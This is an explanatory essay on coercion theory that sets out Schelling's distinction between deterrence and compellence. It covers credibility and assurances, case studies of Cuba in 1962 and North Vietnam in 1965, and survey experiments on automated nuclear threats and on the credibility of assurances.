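# Compellence and Deterrence: How the Status Quo Separates Two Forms of State Power

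## Coercion, deterrence and compellence: the basic terms

Governments threaten each other for two broad purposes. A deterrent threat, such as "do not cross this line", is meant to keep a neighbour where it is. A compellent threat, such as "leave that island", is meant to make the neighbour move. The same ships and missiles may back either kind of threat. The difference lies in what the neighbour must do to escape harm. It can comply with a deterrent threat by continuing not to cross the line, but a compellent threat requires it to act, and the government making the threat usually has to move first to bring that about.

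Most of this vocabulary comes from Thomas Schelling, an economist who wrote about bargaining and nuclear strategy during the Cold War. *Coercion Theory*, Biddle's introduction for soldiers and officials, traces the modern study of coercion to Schelling's 1966 book *Arms and Influence*.

### Brute force and coercion

"The Diplomacy of Violence", the opening chapter of Schelling (1966), contrasts taking what one wants with making someone hand it over. Taking is brute force. An army that overruns a province, or holds one against attack, must be strong enough to beat the opposing army, and what the enemy wants or fears hardly matters. Making someone hand it over is coercion, which relies on threats and so works through those wants and fears. Unless the motive is revenge or sport, burning a harvest is useful only if someone changes course to avoid the next fire, since the burning itself captures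 no territory and blocks no advance.

Coercion requires harm that the target expects and can avoid. Giving way cannot undo past damage, so only future harm can affect the target's decision. A target that will suffer whatever it does has no reason to give way. Schelling wrote that certain death may stun a man, "but it gives him no choice". Hostage-takers face both conditions, because a captive is worth something to them only while alive, and only if the other side believes that paying will bring the captive home.

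Schelling thought the division between brute force and coercion mattered so much in the nuclear age for two further reasons. First, two states cannot both overpower each other, but they can both hurt each other badly. In 1966 nobody thought the Soviet Union could conquer Chicago, but nobody doubted that it could wreck the city. Second, brute force is not enough when one side needs the other to do something. A strong man can knock another down, but to walk him to jail he needs a hold that hurts when the prisoner resists and eases when he walks.

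The same act can belong to either category, depending on its purpose. In Schelling's example, prison meant to keep burglars off the streets succeeds by locking up as many of them as possible, while prison meant to frighten people out of burglary succeeds when there is hardly anyone to lock up. The category can also depend on the level of analysis. German bombs in 1940 were pure terror to Londoners, but to Churchill's government, which a few casualties were not going to sway, they meant late trains and lost working hours.

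### Two kinds of coercion, and a word for the second

Coercion means influencing another actor's choices by threatening or inflicting harm that the actor can avoid by complying. It has two forms. Deterrence is a threat meant to keep another actor from doing something it has not yet done. Compellence is a threat, or harm already under way, meant to make another actor do something, undo something or stop.

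The Gulf crisis of 1990–91, as Biddle describes it, involved deterrence, compellence and brute force. After Iraq seized Kuwait, the United States sent troops to the region to deter an Iraqi move into Saudi Arabia. In January 1991 American and allied aircraft struck Iraq, largely to compel it to leave Kuwait. Other strikes, inside Kuwait, mainly wore down the Iraqi forces there. If Iraq still refused to leave, the coalition was ready to drive the Iraqi army out, which would require no decision from Baghdad.

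Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960, reprinted 1980) separates a threat meant to make an adversary do something, or stop doing it, from a threat meant to keep him from starting. Schelling did not yet have a noun for the distinction, but the passage is under a heading about risky behaviour and "compellent" threats, with the adjective in quotation marks.

Schelling introduced the noun six years later in *The Art of Commitment*, the second chapter of *Arms and Influence*, after finding a fault in each of the available English words. "Coercion" also covers deterrence. "Intimidation" does not specify what behaviour the threatener wants. "Compulsion" would do, except that its adjective is "compulsive". Schelling liked "persuasion" and "dissuasion", which the political scientist J. David Singer had proposed, but a "persuasive" threat sounds like a believable one, whatever its purpose. He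 settled on "compellence", calling it "the best I can do".

English pairs "offense" with "defense" but had no such partner for "deterrence", and he explained this gap politically. The United States had announced that it meant to contain its rivals rather than roll them back. Because it saw itself this way, it had talked a great deal about deterring and had never agreed on a term for the more active kind of threat.

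Scholars adopted the new word, though not entirely consistently. Bratton's *When Is Coercion Successful?* (2005) sorts the main authors by usage. Schelling, Daniel Ellsberg and Lawrence Freedman, among others, treat deterrence and compellence as two types of coercion. Alexander George, Janice Gross Stein and Robert Pape use "coercion" only for compellent threats and contrast it with deterrence. "Coercion is harder than deterrence" is therefore a substantive claim in Pape's usage but makes little sense in Schelling's, where deterrence is a type of coercion.

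Military usage has been even looser. When Biddle wrote, an unpublished revision of the main American joint doctrine used "compellence" for what Schelling had called brute force, which would have reversed his distinction between the two. A separate doctrine note from December 2019 used the terms correctly.

### The parts of a threat and the rule for complying

A coercive threat has four parts. The first is a demand, such as to stay behind the line or get off the island. The second is a threatened harm, such as shelling, a blockade or the loss of trade. The third is credibility, or how strongly the target believes the harm will follow if it refuses. The fourth is an assurance, stated or implied, that the harm will not come, or will stop, if the target complies.

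People tend to forget that a deterrent threat also needs an assurance. As Schelling pointed out, "One more step and I shoot" deters only because the listener also hears "and if you stop, I won't". Without that assurance, the listener may as well keep walking or shoot first.

The size of a threat does not determine its credibility. Bratton gives the example of a state that threatens nuclear attack over a trade dispute. The harm would be enormous, but nobody would believe the threat. Schelling uses a scene from the film of *A High Wind in Jamaica*, in which a pirate captain holds a knife to a captive's throat to learn where the money is hidden. All three men present know that a man with a cut throat cannot talk, so the captive says nothing, the mate laughs, and the captain puts the knife away.

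These parts fit together in a simple rule. A target complies when the harm it expects from refusing is greater than the cost of complying. Let *H* be how bad the threatened harm would be for the target, *p* the probability the target gives to that harm arriving if it refuses, and *C* what compliance would cost it. The target gives way when

*p* × *H* > *C*.

Suppose a government rates the harm from a bombardment of its ports at 100 on some scale, and thinks there is an even chance of bombardment if it refuses to leave the island. The expected harm of refusing is 50. The government leaves if it rates the harm of leaving at 30, but stays if it rates that harm at 70, even though it would rather lose the island than suffer certain bombardment. If it stays, the challenger can threaten something worse, make the existing threat more believable, or ask for less.

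This form of the rule assumes that the assurance is credible. If a target expects to be bombarded whether or not it leaves, the bombardment is not a consequence of refusing, so *p* × *H* is smaller.

*C* includes more than the thing demanded. For a government told not to cross a line, it is whatever the government hoped to gain by crossing it. For a government told to leave an island, it is the island plus whatever the government loses by being seen to back down. Schelling explicitly counted losses of prestige, reputation and self-respect, and said they can outweigh the threat.

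He also argued that coercion requires the coercer to want the target's compliance more than the target's suffering. Two enemies who each valued the other's pain above everything else would have nothing to trade, and would go on hurting each other.

The rule helps keep track of the variables, but it is limited as an explanation. *H*, *p* and *C* are the target's own judgements, which outsiders cannot see, so after any refusal an analyst can say that *C* must have been higher than it looked. Used that way, the rule explains nothing because it would fit any outcome. It has explanatory value only when an analyst estimates the quantities from other evidence before the target decides.

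It also treats a government as a single decision-maker. Bratton notes that the target government usually includes people who have staked their careers on the policy the other side wants reversed, and no plausible increase in pressure will move them. Schelling similarly argued that Japan's surrender in 1945 owed as much to shifts in who held authority in Tokyo as to anyone changing his mind. Some of Hitler's generals could be coerced even though he could not, but their plot against him failed.

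### Other ways of sorting threats

Three more pairs of terms recur throughout the literature. Scholars developed them mostly for deterrence, but they apply to compellence too.

Punishment and denial are two ways of influencing the target's choice. A state using punishment threatens to make refusal painful, for instance with nuclear retaliation or severe economic sanctions. A state using denial threatens to make the forbidden act fail, typically by deploying enough troops to defeat an invasion. In the rule, punishment raises *H*, while denial mostly lowers *C*, because a government that expects to fail gives up little by not trying. Both methods also serve compellence. Air strikes can hurt a country until it withdraws from a territory, or cut the supplies its army needs to stay there. Mazarr, in *Understanding Deterrence* (2018), reports that most classic studies consider denial the more reliable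 basis for deterrence, since an aggressor can see the troops but may doubt the defender's will to punish.

Direct deterrence protects a state's own territory, while extended deterrence protects another state's and is harder to make credible. Schelling remarked that no one doubted American troops would defend California, but that he had heard Frenchmen doubt whether they would defend France. Formal treaties reduce this doubt but do not remove it. Mazarr considers Article 5 of the North Atlantic Treaty arguably the strongest American commitment of this kind, but it obliges each member to take "such action as it deems necessary", which lets the member choose its response.

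General deterrence is a standing threat that discourages challenges from arising, while immediate deterrence is a specific threat made when a challenge is being prepared. Morgan (2009), in *General deterrence*, sets three conditions for general deterrence: at least one of two opponents would consider attacking if a good occasion arose; the other keeps forces and warns that it would respond; and because of that threat, the first never gets beyond preliminary thoughts of attack. General deterrence is hard to study, as Morgan concedes, because when it succeeds there is no challenge to observe.

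Researchers have therefore concentrated on crises. Freedman (2021) points out in *The Evolution of Deterrence Strategy and Research* that this skews the record, because a crisis is by definition a moment when deterrence is barely working. Deterrence is most successful when a state's neighbours have stopped thinking about attacking it, but such a state will hardly appear in these studies.

All of these terms depend on a starting point that their definitions do not supply. "Leave that island" is a demand for change if the garrison's presence counts as the existing state of affairs. But if the garrison landed last week on territory the threatening government regards as its own, that government will say it is only asking for things to stay as they were. The order to leave, the ships offshore and the troops on the beach are the same in both descriptions, so whether the threat preserves or changes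 the status quo depends on which starting point is used.

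## Who must move first, and by when

Even when two governments agree on what the status quo is, a threat meant to preserve it works differently from one meant to change it. Schelling compared the difference to that between statics and dynamics. He said the two kinds of threat differ in who takes the first overt step, whether the threat needs a deadline, how clear the demand is, how visible compliance is, and how the harm connects to the demand. The political scientist David Baldwin later replied that much of this difference depends on how one words the threat.

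### The first step

A driver who wants to stop another car from passing can park across the road and wait. The cars will collide only if the other driver chooses to hit him. If the other driver wants the parked car out of his way, he can threaten to ram it, but while he can still brake, the parked driver may expect him to. In Schelling's account, the approaching driver has to go too fast to stop in time, so that only the parked driver can prevent the crash.

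Before an accident, there is often a period when only one party can still avoid it. Under the legal doctrine of the "last clear chance", that party is responsible. Schelling argued that when both sides dread a collision, the advantage often goes to the one who arranges for the other to have the last clear chance, as the parked driver does.

The moving driver wants to reach a point where only the parked driver can prevent a crash, but he may be unable to arrange this. If he needs three seconds to stop, and the parked driver needs five to start his engine and pull clear, then between five and three seconds before impact only the moving driver can prevent the crash. If he were driving a lorry that needed eight seconds to stop, only the parked driver could prevent the crash between eight and five seconds before impact.

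Schelling found the same principle in Xenophon, the Greek commander and writer. When Xenophon expected an attack, he placed his men with their backs to an impassable ravine so the enemy could see that his men could not retreat. He left the defenders a way out when he had to storm a hill himself.

Who must move first also affects how much harm a state can usefully threaten. A state can deter an advance with a trip-wire attached to a charge that would kill everyone on both sides. The threatened harm can far exceed the value of the ground being protected, because if the threat works, the charge never goes off. Threatening to throw a large bomb unless somebody moves is less effective, because nobody believes the threat until the bomb is thrown, and by then the damage is done.

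### Harm that continues until the target acts

Often the only way to become committed to an action is to begin it. A state that wants to compel a target therefore tends to begin the harm and continue it *until* the target acts, whereas a state that wants to deter threatens harm *if* the target acts. The compelling state must also endure the effects of its own action until the pressure works.

President Truman took an action of this kind in June 1945. French troops under de Gaulle had occupied the Aosta Valley in northern Italy, against Allied plans, and had announced that they would treat any attempt to dislodge them as hostile. Truman told de Gaulle that the French army would receive no more American supplies until it withdrew. The French depended completely on those supplies, and the pressure worked. Schelling noted that cutting them off was not quite hostile enough to provoke a fight.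 The United States could also keep up the cutoff with very little effort.

Only future harm can sway the target, so its decision depends on how long it expects the challenger to continue. Suppose a blockade does the target 5 units of harm a week and complying would do it 40. The target will comply only if it expects the blockade to last more than another eight weeks. If it thinks the challenger will run out of money or patience in five weeks, it will wait, even if it is suffering far more than the challenger.

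A challenger that cannot sustain steady harm can create a risk of disaster instead. The threat "Row, or I'll tip the boat over and drown us both" is not believable, but a man who starts rocking the boat, and does not fully control what happens next, is harder to ignore. Brinkmanship, in Schelling's sense, means intentionally creating such a risk without intending the disaster. Both sides must be able to bear the risk until the target has had time to comply, and the risk accumulates. If each day of a crisis carries a 2 per cent chance of catastrophe, the chance is about 18 per cent after ten days and about 45 per cent after thirty.

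### Deadlines and clear demands

A deterrent threat does not need a deadline. A state that mines a line, for example, is content to wait indefinitely, because the mines explode only if someone crosses it. A compellent threat needs a deadline because the target could otherwise keep putting off compliance. The deadline must give the target enough time to comply, but not so much that it doesn't need to.

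Many demands cannot be met as quickly as a crisis requires. Schelling's example is a six-week bombing campaign that is to end once guerrillas have been quiet for six months. When compliance means sustained good behaviour, the challenger needs either a campaign it can resume or something it can hold as a guarantee after the pressure stops. Schelling cites Lord Portal's account of the British air force bombing the villages of Arab tribesmen, after warnings that let the inhabitants leave. The British terms included a fine and hostages, apparently so that the British could enforce the settlement without bombing again.

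Compellent demands are also harder to make clear, because "go back" raises the question of how far, while "stop where you are" does not. A deterrent force's position often shows what it would resist, as the Western garrison's clearly did in West Berlin. Had the same troops pushed into East Berlin to make Soviet or East German forces give way, their position would not have shown where they meant to stop. Schelling saw the same difficulty in any Western move to relieve Budapest during the Hungarian rising of 1956. If the Soviets had given way at first, the objective might have grown from Budapest to all of Hungary, and it was unclear what would have come after that. A challenger can promise to stop at a given point, but the target has to believe the promise.

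### Being seen to comply

A government deterred by a threat can deny that the threat influenced it. Mainland China never had to admit that American threats kept it from attacking Quemoy, a small island off its coast held by the rival Chinese government on Formosa (Taiwan). The Soviet Union could keep saying that it had never meant to invade Western Europe. There may not even have been a decision to conceal, because a threat in place early enough can prevent the temptation from arising.

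Compliance with a compellent threat is much harder to pass off as something a state already planned to do. After Castro's government cut off the water to the American naval base at Guantánamo, an American withdrawal would have been a conspicuous surrender. Schelling observed that if an earthquake had dried up the supply, the Americans might have decided the base was no longer worth the expense and left without embarrassment.

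Compellent pressure can therefore raise both sides of the previous section's rule, *p* × *H* > *C*. It increases the expected harm of refusing (*p* × *H*), but it also increases what the target would lose by complying (*C*), because the target would now be giving way in public. John Foster Dulles, Eisenhower's secretary of state, used to say that the United States had no vital interest in Quemoy but could not afford to evacuate it under duress. A challenger that wants a public submission can exploit this effect, but one that only wants the behaviour to change is better off keeping its demand quiet.

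### Connecting the harm to the demand

Troops in Berlin defended Berlin, so the response was physically tied to the act it was meant to prevent. Harm meant to compel does not need that physical tie. Schelling asked why, when Soviet missiles appeared in Cuba, President Kennedy could not have blockaded Vladivostok, on the Soviet Pacific coast, and announced that the two were connected.

Habit and a sense of what is reasonable are part of the answer, but he also gave practical reasons. An action at the place in dispute helps to communicate the demand and shows its limits. If Soviet aircraft harassed an American airline in the Berlin air corridor, the airline could infer that its polar flights were not at issue. If they harassed the polar flights and said the reason was Berlin, the airline would have more cause to doubt that the harassment would end when the Berlin flights did.

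Schelling sorted compellent actions by who can end the harm once it has begun.

| Who can stop the action | What ends the harm | The difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Only the target | Compliance, automatically | States can rarely arrange it; an armed convoy on the Berlin autobahn sometimes comes close |
| Either side | Compliance, or a change of mind by the challenger | The target may wait for the challenger to turn aside |
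| The challenger, but only after the target complies | Compliance, and then the challenger's decision to stop | The target may expect further demands |
| Only the challenger, at any time | The challenger's decision alone | Compliance need make no difference |

The arrangement in the top row is ideal because only the target holds the last clear chance. It is also the riskiest for a challenger that has misjudged its opponent or asked for something impossible, because the challenger cannot call the action off.

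### Cuba, 1962

The Cuban missile crisis began with a deterrent threat that failed. The CIA file *Presidential Statements Concerning Cuba Before the Discovery of the Missiles* includes Kennedy's two public warnings. On 4 September 1962 he said that there was no evidence of offensive ground-to-ground missiles in Cuba, and that if there were, "the gravest issues would arise". On 11 September the Soviet government declared that it had no need to station such missiles outside its own territory. On 13 September Kennedy said that if Cuba became a significant offensive base for the Soviet Union, the United States would do whatever was necessary to protect its own security and that of its allies. He did not specify a response in either warning.

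Schelling thought that part of the American threat had been unclear or hard to believe, and that it was not automatic like a trip-wire. Later evidence suggests that it also came late. *Blundering on the Brink*, by the historians Sergey Radchenko and Vladislav Zubok, reports that a Soviet commander disguised as an agricultural expert brought Castro the missile proposal about seven weeks before July 1962, roughly three months before Kennedy's first warning. By September the operation was already under way, and Kennedy did not know that he was demanding that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, reverse it rather than refrain from starting it.

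The warnings did commit Kennedy. On 16 October, the day he learned that a reconnaissance aircraft had photographed the missile sites, he told his advisers that he should perhaps have said "we don't care", but that since he had said the opposite, doing nothing would increase the risks (quoted in Bernstein, *Reconsidering the Perilous Cuban Missile Crisis 50 Years Later*). McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, later admitted that as far as he could remember, no one in September had thought about what to do if Moscow ignored the warnings (quoted in the New York Review of Books).

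The Americans had some time because they found the missiles before the missiles were operational. In *The Cuban Missile Crisis, 1962*, George quotes Kennedy's view that he would probably have chosen less prudently if he had needed to act within the first twenty-four hours.

With the missiles already in Cuba, the next overt act was up to Washington. In a televised speech on the evening of 22 October, Kennedy called the deployment an "unjustified change in the status quo", demanded that the Soviet Union dismantle and withdraw the weapons under United Nations supervision, and declared a naval "quarantine" on offensive military equipment bound for Cuba. The formal proclamation in the CIA file set the quarantine to begin at 2 p.m. Greenwich time on 24 October, about a day and a half after the speech. It allowed the navy to use force only against ships that refused directions, or in self-defence.

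Schelling admired the blockade because it turned a compellent problem partly back into a deterrent one, although it could not remove the missiles. Once the American ships were in position, the navy could wait, and Moscow had to decide whether to send its freighters into the blockade. Moscow could still call the freighters back by radio. The American ships could physically have let them pass, but the diplomatic consequences of doing so after such a public declaration made that nearly impossible.

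Dobbs (2008), in *One Minute to Midnight*, plotted the ships' positions and found that Khrushchev had ordered his missile-carrying ships to turn round on the morning of 23 October, before the quarantine took effect. Sixteen of them received the order. On the 24th, when Kennedy's advisers were expecting an interception at any minute, the nearest two were more than 500 nautical miles away and heading home. This contradicts the popular version, in which the two fleets came within sight of each other and the Soviets blinked. Khrushchev let five ships that were already close to Cuba continue, one of them carrying nuclear warheads. The episode still fits Schelling's mechanism, since Moscow did take its chance to turn aside, a day early. But it was less of a test of nerve at sea than he and his contemporaries could have known.

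Turning the ships round did not remove the missiles already in Cuba, where construction was continuing. That required an ordinary compellent threat with a deadline. On the evening of 27 October, hours after an American reconnaissance aircraft was shot down over Cuba, the President's brother Robert Kennedy met the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. Kennedy wrote in his *Memorandum for Dean Rusk on Meeting with Anatoly F. Dobrynin* (1962) that he had told Dobrynin the United States had to have a commitment "by at least tomorrow", and that if the Soviets did not remove the bases, the Americans would. He added that this was "not an ultimatum".

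Robert Kennedy's message plainly had the content of an ultimatum. Dobrynin's cable to Moscow, which the National Security Archive has published in translation, suggests why Kennedy avoided the word. Dobrynin replied to him that the Soviet government would of course accept no ultimatums, and that it was good the Americans realised this. The deadline was necessary, but calling it a deadline would have made compliance more humiliating.

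The Americans also kept a concession secret. Dobrynin asked about the American missiles in Turkey. According to his cable, Robert Kennedy replied that the President was ready to come to an agreement, that withdrawal would take four or five months, and that the President could say nothing about it in public. According to the memorandum, Robert Kennedy insisted that there could be no deal, but someone has crossed out by hand a sentence about settling the matter in four or five months. On 28 October, Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles from Cuba. Two days later, in the *Telegram from Soviet Ambassador to the USA A F Dobrynin* (1962), the ambassador reported that Robert Kennedy had confirmed the understanding on Turkey, on condition that nobody mention a link with Cuba.

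In 1966 Schelling could mention such a bargain only as a widespread suspicion. Theodore Sorensen, Kennedy's speechwriter and the editor of Robert Kennedy's posthumous memoir, settled the question at a conference in Moscow in 1989. According to the National Security Archive, he admitted that he had cut an explicit reference to the deal from the memoir. Because Khrushchev received something in return, the crisis is weaker evidence for what threats alone can achieve than it seemed in 1966. It is better evidence for the point about visibility, since Washington too was willing to give something up as long as nobody could see it yielding to pressure.

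### North Vietnam, 1965

In Cuba the American government knew what it wanted the Soviets to do, knew they could do it, and had a fair idea of how long it would take and how to check that it was done. It had none of these advantages when it began bombing North Vietnam in early 1965. The bombing was broadly meant to make the government in Hanoi reduce its support for the Vietcong, the insurgents in South Vietnam. Journalists complained that President Johnson had not said exactly what he was demanding, and asked how Hanoi could comply with a demand it did not understand.

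Schelling, writing during the bombing, suggested that the vagueness might have been deliberate. If journalists could tell what Johnson wanted, they could also tell when Hanoi had given in. A demand sent privately, or left for Hanoi to infer, would be less embarrassing to meet.

He also suggested that the Americans may not have known what to ask for. They may not have known how much control Hanoi had over the Vietcong, and Hanoi may not have known either. Its help included supplies, training, advisers, and sanctuary for the wounded, and it was unclear which of these mattered most or which Hanoi could withdraw quickly. In that case the United States could only demand a weaker insurgency without specifying how Hanoi should bring it about, as a father might demand better grades without saying how his son should get them.

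Compliance is harder to judge when a state demands a result rather than a specific action. Hanoi might have tried to weaken the Vietcong and failed, or the Vietcong might have weakened for other reasons. Either way, the Americans would have struggled to know when to stop bombing, and Hanoi would have had little reason to think any particular step would end it. The bombing also made every conciliatory step look like surrender. Schelling admitted that too little information was public for him to judge the case.

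The campaign, Operation Rolling Thunder, failed. Bowdoin College's *Historical Analysis*, a teaching page, attributes the failure to too small a penalty for refusal. That may be right, but the penalty is only one term in the rule. If Hanoi could not tell what would stop the bombing, heavier bombing would not have helped much, because complying would not have looked like a way to end it.

### Would an automatic threat work better?

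If Kennedy's September warnings failed partly because they were not automatic, one remedy is to let a machine make the decision. The prospect of ruin would not stop a computer from carrying out a threat unless someone had programmed it to. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a partly automated system of this kind, known as Dead Hand or Perimeter. Once switched on, it looked for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected them and had also lost contact with the leadership, it would pass launch authority to an officer in a protected bunker.

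Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, tested whether people find automated nuclear threats more convincing. They ran three survey experiments in Britain, all set in 2030 after a Russian invasion of Estonia. In the scenario, Vladimir Putin warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces there. Participants first read an ambiguous warning that did not mention nuclear use. They then read two versions in which Putin explicitly threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon. In one he kept control of the launch, and in the other an artificial intelligence system would launch automatically if it detected a NATO attack.

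The first experiment, in September 2023, used 800 members of the public, each of whom saw one of the two explicit threats. The share who thought Russian nuclear use more likely than not if NATO crossed the line rose from 35 per cent after the ambiguous warning to 56 per cent after an explicit threat, and support for crossing the line fell from 54 to 45 per cent. People who read about the automated system put the chance of nuclear use 12.3 percentage points higher than people who read that Putin would decide, and more of them strongly opposed crossing the line (20 per cent against 10.9 per cent).

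The wording of that experiment probably contributed to its result. One group was told that a computer "rather than Putin" would make the final decision, which rules out an override. Schwartz and Horowitz dropped the phrase for a second experiment on about 1,060 people in February 2024. The automated threat was still more credible, but its additional effect on willingness to back down was no longer statistically significant.

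The third experiment, in October 2024, used 117 Members of Parliament, who read both explicit versions in random order. The MPs put the chance of nuclear use at 38.5 per cent when Putin would decide and 39.1 per cent when the machine would, not a detectable difference. But they were about 9 percentage points less likely to support crossing the line when the threat was automated. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates for an unfamiliar system, or may have thought that an automated threat would give them a better excuse to offer voters for backing down. The experiment tested neither explanation.

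These results support the idea that giving up control can make a threat more effective, though the support is weakest among the people closest to real decisions. In the story, British and American intelligence have confirmed that the system is on, whereas a real government in a crisis would have to convince its opponent of that. The threat also works like a trip-wire, with no deadline and no consequence unless NATO acts. Schwartz and Horowitz note that one could call it deterrence, because NATO has not yet attacked, or compellence, because Russia wants NATO to abandon part of an existing commitment to defend its members. Either way, they did not test an automated threat that forces someone to move by a certain date. A machine making that kind of threat would also have to recognise compliance, which Vietnam suggests could be difficult.

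Schwartz and Horowitz warn against reading their findings as a case for building such systems, which could raise the risk of nuclear use and worsen suspicion between rivals. In the first experiment, the public put the chance of an accidental launch more than 13 points higher under automation, although the MPs' estimates did not differ significantly. Schwartz and Horowitz recommend that states prepare for adversaries tempted by automation, and they raise the possibility of international agreements to limit it.

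### Where the contrast fades

Schelling cautioned against pressing the contrast between passive deterrence and active compellence too far. Some deterrent threats are not believable in advance, and the defender has to make them credible after the attack has begun. An army may resist an invasion it cannot stop to show the invader that going on will bring unacceptable losses. This can work only if the attack takes time. If the forbidden act is finished at once and cannot be reversed, the defender has no second chance to deter it, although a hard-fought defence may still discourage the next attacker. Schelling credited the fifteenth-century Swiss with earning a reputation that discouraged attackers, partly by the way they lost battles.

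Deterrent threats can also be unclear. In the 1950s the United States signalled that it might help defend Quemoy if an attack there was the prelude to an attack on Formosa. Beijing had to guess how Washington would interpret Chinese intentions, and no trip-wire marked where the Americans would fight. Threats meant to stop an action already under way fall between deterrence and compellence, since the target has to change its behaviour but may know exactly what to stop.

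Once fighting starts, the difference between deterrence and compellence may disappear. Two armies struggling over a province use much the same methods whether they are taking, holding or recovering it, and each may be trying to hurt the other into giving way. Schelling noted that in the Korean War, American troops were often tactically on the defensive in North Korea and on the offensive in South Korea. He thought only the two sides' demands might still differ. The side that held the territory before the war can ask for the old boundary, while the attacker's demands may have no such obvious limit.

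## The promise to stop if the target complies

A target that is thinking of giving in has to consider that it may suffer the harm anyway or receive another demand. The assurance in a coercive threat is a promise that neither will happen, and Schelling thought compellers had more trouble making this promise believable than deterrers did.

A deterrer needs to give an assurance too, but it can usually show good faith by doing nothing. It promises not to shoot as long as the other side stays where it is, and the other side can see it keeping that promise every day.

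In Schelling's example, the compeller orders the other side to move back a mile. He has to promise that if they do, he will neither shoot nor demand a second mile. They cannot test either promise without first giving up the ground. The best advance evidence he can offer is a long record of keeping his word. Even a sincere promise may not last, because coercive campaigns produce surprises that tempt the compeller to change his aims halfway through.

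In *The Art of Coercion*, Pauly (2025) describes how the United States added demands after Japan offered concessions before the Pacific War. The United States supplied about 80 per cent of Japan's oil, and in 1941 it cut the supply to make Japan give up its expansion in Asia. In late August the Japanese ambassador offered significant concessions. Roosevelt responded on 3 September by adding two conditions. The ambassador conceded more the next day, and the Americans refused that too. When talks resumed in November, Washington added ten further demands. Following the political scientist Dale Copeland, Pauly argues that Japan's leaders concluded the embargo would continue whatever they did. He accepts that no theory of coercion can fully explain why they then attacked a much stronger country.

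### What yielding costs

In the rule from the first section, a target complies when *p* × *H*, the harm it expects from refusing, is greater than *C*, the cost of complying. The fear of further demands makes *C* larger. Let *x* be what the target loses by yielding now, *y* the further loss that later demands would cause, and *r* the probability that yielding brings that further loss. The target gives way when

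*p* × *H* > *x* + *r* × *y*.

Take the government from the earlier example, which rates the bombardment of its ports at 100, thinks there is an even chance of it, and rates the loss of its island at 30. Suppose it also holds a coastal province, whose loss it rates at 60. If it is sure the challenger wants only the island, *r* is 0. Its expected loss is 30 if it yields and 50 if it refuses, so it leaves the island. If it thinks there is an even chance that yielding will lead to the loss of the province, *r* is 0.5. Its expected loss from yielding is then 30 + 0.5 × 60 = 60, so it stays. The threat is as strong as before, but it fails once *r* rises above one third.

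*r* includes only the extra risk that yielding creates. If the challenger is equally likely to take the province whether or not the target gives up the island, that risk is no reason to keep the island. Yielding can create extra risk by making the target weaker or more dependent. Pauly notes that when Czechoslovakia ceded the Sudetenland to Germany in 1938, it also gave up its border fortifications. Hawaii's sugar growers came to rely on American buyers after a trade agreement in 1876, and in the renewal talks Washington used that reliance to demand exclusive rights to Pearl Harbor.

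A state can also gain a reputation for giving in. Sechser (2011), in *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001*, reports the political scientist Barry Posen's argument that yielding to a compellent threat invites further predation, while yielding to a deterrent threat does not. The claim about deterrent threats seems too strong. A state that gives up a planned action under threat may also look easy to coerce, even though it has not surrendered any fortifications.

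The other fear is that the harm will come anyway. If *q* is the probability of the harm after compliance, it counts against yielding, and the rule becomes

(*p* − *q*) × *H* > *x* + *r* × *y*.

Even if the government is certain that the challenger wants only the island, a one-in-four chance of bombardment after it leaves is enough to make it stay. Leaving would reduce the expected harm by only 25, and the island is worth 30.

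Ransomware victims face the same calculation. In May 2017 hackers linked to North Korea locked the files on about 230,000 computers and demanded $300 to $600 for each. Victims had little reason to think that paying would unlock anything, and the hackers made little effort to restore files. Pauly reports that only about 300 victims had paid after a week. Some of the others presumably had backups, so doubt about the hackers' promise cannot explain all the refusals.

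### When strength makes the promise harder to believe

States usually aim compellent threats at much weaker adversaries, and these threats often fail, even though a challenger's military strength makes the threatened harm larger and more likely. *Goliath's Curse* (Sechser, 2010) attributes this to the target's concern for its reputation. A weak target that gives in to a strong challenger shows that threats work on it, so it may resist, even in a war it expects to lose, to discourage the next demand. It has more reason to expect another demand from a strong challenger, which loses less by fighting and can therefore threaten again more readily.

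Coercion can still succeed. In the model in *Goliath's Curse*, a challenger that recognises how yielding would damage the target's reputation can ask for less or offer something in return, and the target will then accept. Sechser also argues that military strength creates information problems that hinder this adjustment, so a strong challenger may ask for too much without realising it.

Finland in 1939 is the standard example. Stalin's government negotiated with the Finns for months and threatened them, but they refused its terms and fought a much larger army. The Batten School's *Putin is discovering that overwhelming military power can be a curse* draws a parallel with Ukraine in 2022. Once the war began, Stalin tried to install a puppet communist government in Finland. This attempt makes the Finns' suspicion of him look reasonable, though it does not prove what he would have done had they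 accepted his terms.

*Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, 2021) offers a simpler explanation. A target that isn't trying to deter anyone may still refuse, because it expects the challenger to keep pressing whether or not it complies. It would then gain nothing by yielding, so it may as well keep what it has. In the rule above, Sechser's argument is mainly about *r*, while this one is closer to being about *q*.

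Historical data do not easily separate these explanations. According to Cebul and colleagues, a later study by Sechser found that targets resisted more often when the challenger was nearby, had attacked them before, or could project power over long distances. All three conditions make further demands more likely, but Sechser acknowledged that his data could not show that targets refused because they expected such demands.

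Cebul and colleagues therefore ran a survey experiment with 1,028 Americans in March 2018. In the scenario, set in 2025, China demands that the United States recognise Chinese sovereignty over the Diaoyu Islands, which Japan administers and calls the Senkakus. The Chinese leader says he looks forward to peaceful relations but threatens "active measures" if Washington refuses. Experts in the scenario take the phrase to mean provocations against American forces in the East China Sea.

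The researchers randomly varied whether China or the United States had military superiority in the region, and whether China had kept an earlier agreement to divide some other islands with Vietnam or pressed Vietnam for more. Respondents then said how likely China was to pressure American forces if Washington refused, how likely it was to do so even if Washington gave way, and how the United States should respond.

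| Change in the scenario | Belief in China's threat | Belief in China's assurance | Willingness to resist |
|---|---|---|---|
| China has military superiority | Rose by about 0.4 points | Fell by about 0.2 points | Fell |
| China kept its earlier agreement | No detectable change | Rose by about a third of a point | Fell by about 13 per cent |

The point changes are on five-point scales. In the scenario, a record of restraint helped China without making its threat less believable, which suggests that a challenger can strengthen its assurances without looking weak. Chinese superiority weakened the assurance, as the theory predicts, but it strengthened the threat more, and on balance respondents became more willing to give way. The experiment supports the mechanism that Cebul and colleagues propose, but not the stronger claim that power makes coercion less likely to succeed overall.

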